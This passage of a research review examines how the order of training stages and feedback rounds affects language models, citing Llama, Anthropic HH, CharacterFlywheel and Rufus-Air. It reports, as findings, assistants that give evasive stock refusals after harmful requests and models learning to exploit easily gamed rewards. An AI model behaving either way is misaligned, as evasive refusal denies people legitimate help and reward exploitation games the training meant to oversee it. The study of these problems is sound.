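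Joint training removes the order of the stages, but some order effects can remain because the examples still come in some sequence. It also can't make conflicting objectives compatible, so the developer still has to decide which to favor when choosing γ.

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares joint and sequential DPO on safety and helpfulness data. The preference pairs came from 16, 32 or 64 sampled answers per prompt. Both approaches gave harmless rates above 97%, but joint training had a higher helpful win rate in all three settings, at 53–54% compared with 34–46%. The comparison doesn't separate the two sequential orders, so one of them might have done better than these figures suggest. Training on helpfulness alone reached a win rate of 68%, well above joint training.

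Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining conflict to the prompts. When a request is purely harmful, the model has little chance to be both safe and helpful, so the model learns to refuse. They use a language model to combine such requests with ordinary ones, then train on the best safe answer and the worst unsafe answer. They report that this raised the average score in joint training by 4.6%.

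The main practical objection to retraining on all the feedback is the extra training it requires. Suppose a developer receives ten equal batches of feedback, one a month, and retrains on everything received so far each time. The total is 55 batches' worth of training, compared with ten if the developer uses each batch once. The developer also has to keep all the old data.

Some stages can't simply be merged either. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on search without first showing it examples, the model produced more badly formatted and cut-off answers. It needed to learn how to use the search tool before rewards for good searches could help.

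### Cheaper ways to protect earlier training

*Replay* mixes some earlier material into later training, which approximates joint training with fewer resources. For models that use tools, full replay requires keeping every old training environment and reward system running. Wang and colleagues tested several alternatives on the model that had finished all four stages.

| Remedy | Maths | Search | Customer service | Instructions |
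|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Feedback from earlier versions | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Replay of saved solutions | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Average of the four versions' weights | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Saved solutions, then a separate adapter per skill | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

The first remedy was to save the model after each stage and use each saved version as a teacher for its own subject. This recovered most of the lost maths and search ability with little loss in other abilities.

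Replaying saved solutions from specialist models, each trained on one skill, recovered slightly more but badly damaged instruction following. Balancing the number of examples from each skill didn't prevent the damage. Replaying old preference pairs might still work, but neither Bhandari and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tried it in their order experiments.

The last remedy gives each skill its own adapter on top of a shared, frozen model. Training one adapter can't alter another, so the order in which they are trained has no effect. The shared model still carries the effects of the original sequence, and the system has to choose the right adapter for each task. This works when tasks are easy to tell apart, such as search and customer service. It suits safety and helpfulness less well, because the same answer, such as one about bleach, has to be both safe and helpful.

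Changing the order takes no extra resources once a developer knows which order is better, but these experiments don't establish a general rule for choosing it. Bhandari and colleagues got slightly better results with harmlessness first. Lin and colleagues published conflicting tables for plain DPO, so which order did better depends on which table is right. Sweeney's method of predicting the better order from the starting model was accurate for very short runs but much less accurate for longer ones.

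A developer can at least choose which objective to favour. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the objective that came last scored higher with both methods, so the most important one should probably go last. Finding the best order by trial would take many training runs for a long pipeline. Four stages have 24 possible orders, and five runs of each would mean training 120 models.

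## Records of multi-round feedback pipelines

Companies that train large assistants seldom publish comparisons of different feedback orders, but some describe in detail how they collected and used feedback over months. In many of these pipelines, the model from one round generates the answers that raters compare in the next. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this loop, in which each round's comparisons shape the preference model, which then shapes the next assistant.

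If the first assistant gives only short answers to the drain question, raters can only compare short answers, and the preference model has no evidence about long ones. Its scores for long answers are guesses, which may make the next assistant wordier or terser. A developer who started with a wordy assistant would collect different comparisons and could end up with a different model, even with the same raters and instructions.

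Acikgoz and colleagues similarly argue that an earlier training stage changes both the starting weights and the training data of the next stage when that next stage is reinforcement learning or distillation.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe an early multi-round feedback pipeline in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters chatted with an assistant, chose between two answers at each turn, and continued the conversation from the one they chose. The answers they compared came from three successive kinds of model.

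| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting assistant, with a preference model picking the best of several answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Assistants trained by reinforcement learning, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

In each round, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new preference model and a new assistant. They wanted new comparisons because the preference models were least reliable on high-scoring answers, which the earlier assistants had rarely written. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers less varied, so the researchers kept several versions of the assistant in use at once.

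To test whether fresher data helped, they trained one assistant on 44,000 comparisons from the first source and another on about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Raters preferred the second assistant. The two runs used the same settings and almost the same amount of data, so the result is good evidence that refreshing the comparisons helps. It doesn't test order, because the second assistant's preference model learned from all three sources mixed.

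The raters also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think rater quality probably improved. The later comparisons may have been more useful partly for that reason. At one point, about 20 people produced about 80% of the data, so individual habits, including any order effects, were less likely to average out than in a large crowd.

### What Llama 2 and Llama 3 kept

Meta collected over a million comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of the assistant, V1 to V5. Before training a new version, the team had raters compare answers from the latest models, because a preference model can quickly lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of answers. The preference models also helped the team choose between candidate assistants in each round, so they could influence later comparisons through that choice as well as through training.

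For the early versions, the team sampled several answers to each prompt from the latest assistant and trained on the one that the preference model scored highest. V3, which learned only from V2's answers, improved overall but was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. They report that this solved the problem but give no figures.

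This decline resembles the forgetting in sequential training, but it probably had a different cause. According to *Llama 2*, each new version started again from the base model, so V3 could not have overwritten a skill stored in V2's weights. More likely, V2's selected answers contained too few good rhymes for V3 to learn from. The team noticed the decline by reading samples, so its size is unknown.

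*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training on feedback. In each round, the preference model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far, while DPO mainly used the newest batches, whose answers were closer to what the current assistant would write. Both the preference model and the assistant started from the pre-trained model, which had not been trained on any feedback.

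Restarting in this way prevents old weights from carrying the effects of earlier rounds forward. But the old comparisons remain, and earlier assistants influenced which answers the raters saw. The Llama 3 team also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings, which might reduce the influence of any one run. When training the preference model on several answers to one prompt, the team shuffled the answers so that their order would not reveal the ranking.

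### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer record from Meta, covering 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers tested four successive preference models, each trained on all the data up to its date, on four batches of comparisons. The table shows how often each preference model picked the answer that raters preferred, where guessing would score 50%.

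| Latest training data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Every model did much worse on the next batch than on the batches it had learned from, which supports collecting new comparisons often. Adding new data did little or no harm to accuracy on old batches. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping their instructions to raters largely unchanged, but they didn't test changed instructions, and pooling all the data makes forgetting unlikely whatever the instructions.

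Version 12 failed. Its answers scored higher on the preference model than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. When Meta released it to some users, their depth of engagement with the product fell by 2.9%. Versions 11 and 12 also used far more emojis. The team changed the rating instructions and the mix of data, and emoji use returned to a more moderate level in versions 13 to 15.

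People corrected the process after noticing the problem in their measurements, though Nie and colleagues call it "self-correcting". A habit that was harder to notice could have lasted longer.

The team also ran a randomised test with two copies of one model, training one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Users engaged 10.6% more deeply with the copy trained on the newer prompts. This shows the value of recent prompts, but it doesn't show whether the order of the two sets would matter, because each copy was trained on only one.

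When comparing two versions before release, the team continued each conversation from a randomly chosen answer, regardless of which one the rater preferred. This keeps the rater's earlier choices from influencing the rest of the test. Lambert identified this influence as a problem in ordinary preference collection.

### A lasting trace of old instructions

Anthropic's assistants from the 2022 project often gave stock replies to sensitive questions, such as "I can't answer that". After one objectionable request, an assistant could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published later that year, attributes this to raters rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests.

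For the later project, the researchers told raters to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. But they used the new instructions only to test finished models. The preference models trained on human harmlessness labels still learned from the old comparisons, and the researchers think this is probably why those models kept rewarding evasiveness.

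The ratings fit this explanation. As training continued, raters began giving lower harmlessness scores to the assistant trained on the old labels. The researchers suspect that the assistant was becoming more evasive and that raters were marking it down for this, following the new instructions.

This case shows that changing raters' instructions has no effect on a preference model until the training data change too. It doesn't show old labels outweighing new ones, because no labels collected under the new instructions went into training. In the earlier project, the weekly rounds had refreshed only the helpfulness data, and nearly all the harmlessness comparisons still came from the starting assistant.

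Adding new labels might also have taken a while to work. Suppose 42,000 old comparisons favour an evasive reply over an explanation 70% of the time, and new ones favour it 20% of the time. If the preference model can't tell old comparisons from new ones, it learns the overall share. With n thousand new comparisons, that share reaches 50% when

0.7 × 42 + 0.2 × n = 0.5 × (42 + n)

The solution is n = 28, so the developer would need more than 28,000 new comparisons before the preference model favoured the explanation, but could get the same change immediately by removing the old comparisons.

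The old instructions may not be the only cause. According to a footnote in *Constitutional AI*, raters in the harmlessness task had to choose the more harmful answer at each turn, and the conversation continued from that answer. Bai and colleagues say the data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but little guidance on how to refuse thoughtfully. They also found that they had trained too hard on harmlessness relative to helpfulness, and that using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

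The later tests also used raters from a different company, which may have affected the scores. But when the researchers replaced the human harmlessness labels with AI labels, the resulting assistant was almost never evasive. This supports the idea that the old labels caused the evasiveness, although that assistant had also gone through the critique-revision loop first. In a cleaner test, raters would relabel a sample of the old pairs under the new instructions, and researchers would train one preference model on each set of labels.

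### Three places for the same stage

Recent reports on open models describe a sequence of different training stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. All three pipelines in the table begin by training the model to imitate good answers.

| Model | Stages after imitation |
|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | Reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, coding with tools, search, human preferences |
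| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Instruction following, mixed skills, distillation, human preferences, long documents, coding, software engineering |
| ZAYA1-8B | Maths and puzzles, tasks of adaptive difficulty, maths and code, then chat, style and instruction following together |

Teams train instruction following early, in the middle or at the end, each for its own reason. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, starts with the stages whose rewards are hardest to exploit and leaves the easier ones until later, so the model has less time to learn to exploit them. The instruction-following stage used an AI judge for some of its rewards, but it ran fairly early because the model could already do most of what it required.

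In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA put instruction-following training first because it can lower human-preference scores, while later preference training has a negligible effect on instruction following. When one stage harms another but not the reverse, it makes sense to run the harmful stage first and repair the damage afterwards. The scores fit this reasoning, since the model scored 83.1% on an instruction-following test after the first stage and 82.9% when finished. But elsewhere in the report, they warn that preference training can partly trade off against instruction following.

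*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training instruction following last so that the model can first learn as much as possible from rewards that a program can check. Wang and colleagues, in their general description of such pipelines, add a final safety stage before release. Putting safety last should favour it if the objective trained last tends to score higher, as in the experiments by Lin and colleagues.

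These reasons are plausible, but none of them comes from running the full pipeline in another order. Chang and colleagues say that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full experiments, and that they inherited the choice to put reasoning before instruction following. They found that instruction-following training helped more after the reasoning stage than directly after imitation, which shows that the earlier stage matters, but they didn't report results for the two stages in reverse order.

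Yang and colleagues write that the best order is "not a universal constant". They changed the order they had used for their previous model, but also improved the imitation data and made the later tasks harder, so comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of order. Like Wang and colleagues, they also used earlier versions of the model as teachers to restore lost abilities. For maths, the teacher was the version from before any reinforcement learning, because some later training had shortened the model's reasoning.

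### A small pipeline in several orders

*SWE-Ladder* (2026) does compare orders in a much smaller pipeline. It trains a model to find the code responsible for a software bug, reproduce the bug, and write a patch. Every schedule used 70 training iterations.

| Order | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Find, reproduce, patch | 16.4% |
| Reproduce, find, patch | 12.6% |
| Patch, reproduce, find | 11.4% |
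| All three together | 12.4% |

The first two orders both end with patching, so the last stage can't explain the difference between them. The result is also a counterexample to the general argument for joint training, perhaps because a model can't practise writing useful patches until it can find the right code.

The evidence is limited. The scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which are consistent with a test of 500 problems. If so, the best order is about 2.3 standard errors ahead of its reverse and 1.7 ahead of the other sequence, without accounting for chance differences between training runs. *PilotRL* (2025) also tests different orders of three stages. In a separate test, leaving out its first stage, which teaches a model to follow a given plan, made the later stages less effective.

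### What the records leave out

None of these developers reports running a full pipeline with its stages in two different orders. Cost is an obvious obstacle. Rufus-Air's imitation stage alone used 512 GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI models, and its seven later stages could be arranged in 5,040 ways.

Several other things change between rounds. The Llama 2 team added a second training method after V4, and the Llama 3 team made prompts harder as the model improved. The social chatbot gained image generation in versions 9 and 10. A later version may therefore be better or worse for reasons unrelated to the order of its feedback.

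Reports also tend to describe failures that the team noticed and fixed, such as the lost rhymes and the excess emojis. Readers can't tell how many other orders a team tried and abandoned, or whether the published one performed much better than the rest.

A small experiment could provide the missing comparison. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* uses a large preference model in place of human raters, which makes repeated rounds affordable. Researchers could prepare two such models, one that accepts evasive refusals and one that prefers explanations. Half the runs would use the first model in round one and the second in round two, and the other half would reverse the order. In both rounds, the current assistant would write the answers.

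Every run would then have the same number of labels from each rater. All of them would next go through an identical third round, with the same prompts and a single rater. If the groups trained in different orders still differed by more than repeated runs in the same order do, the pipeline would be path dependent. Five runs per order would require training only ten small assistants.

Repeating the experiment with answers written in advance would show how much of the difference depends on the assistant shaping its own training data. Another version could discard the round-one comparisons before round two to test whether old labels preserve the effect. Simulated raters don't get tired or anchor on earlier items as people do, so the experiment would measure the effect of the feedback loop separately from order effects in human judgment.
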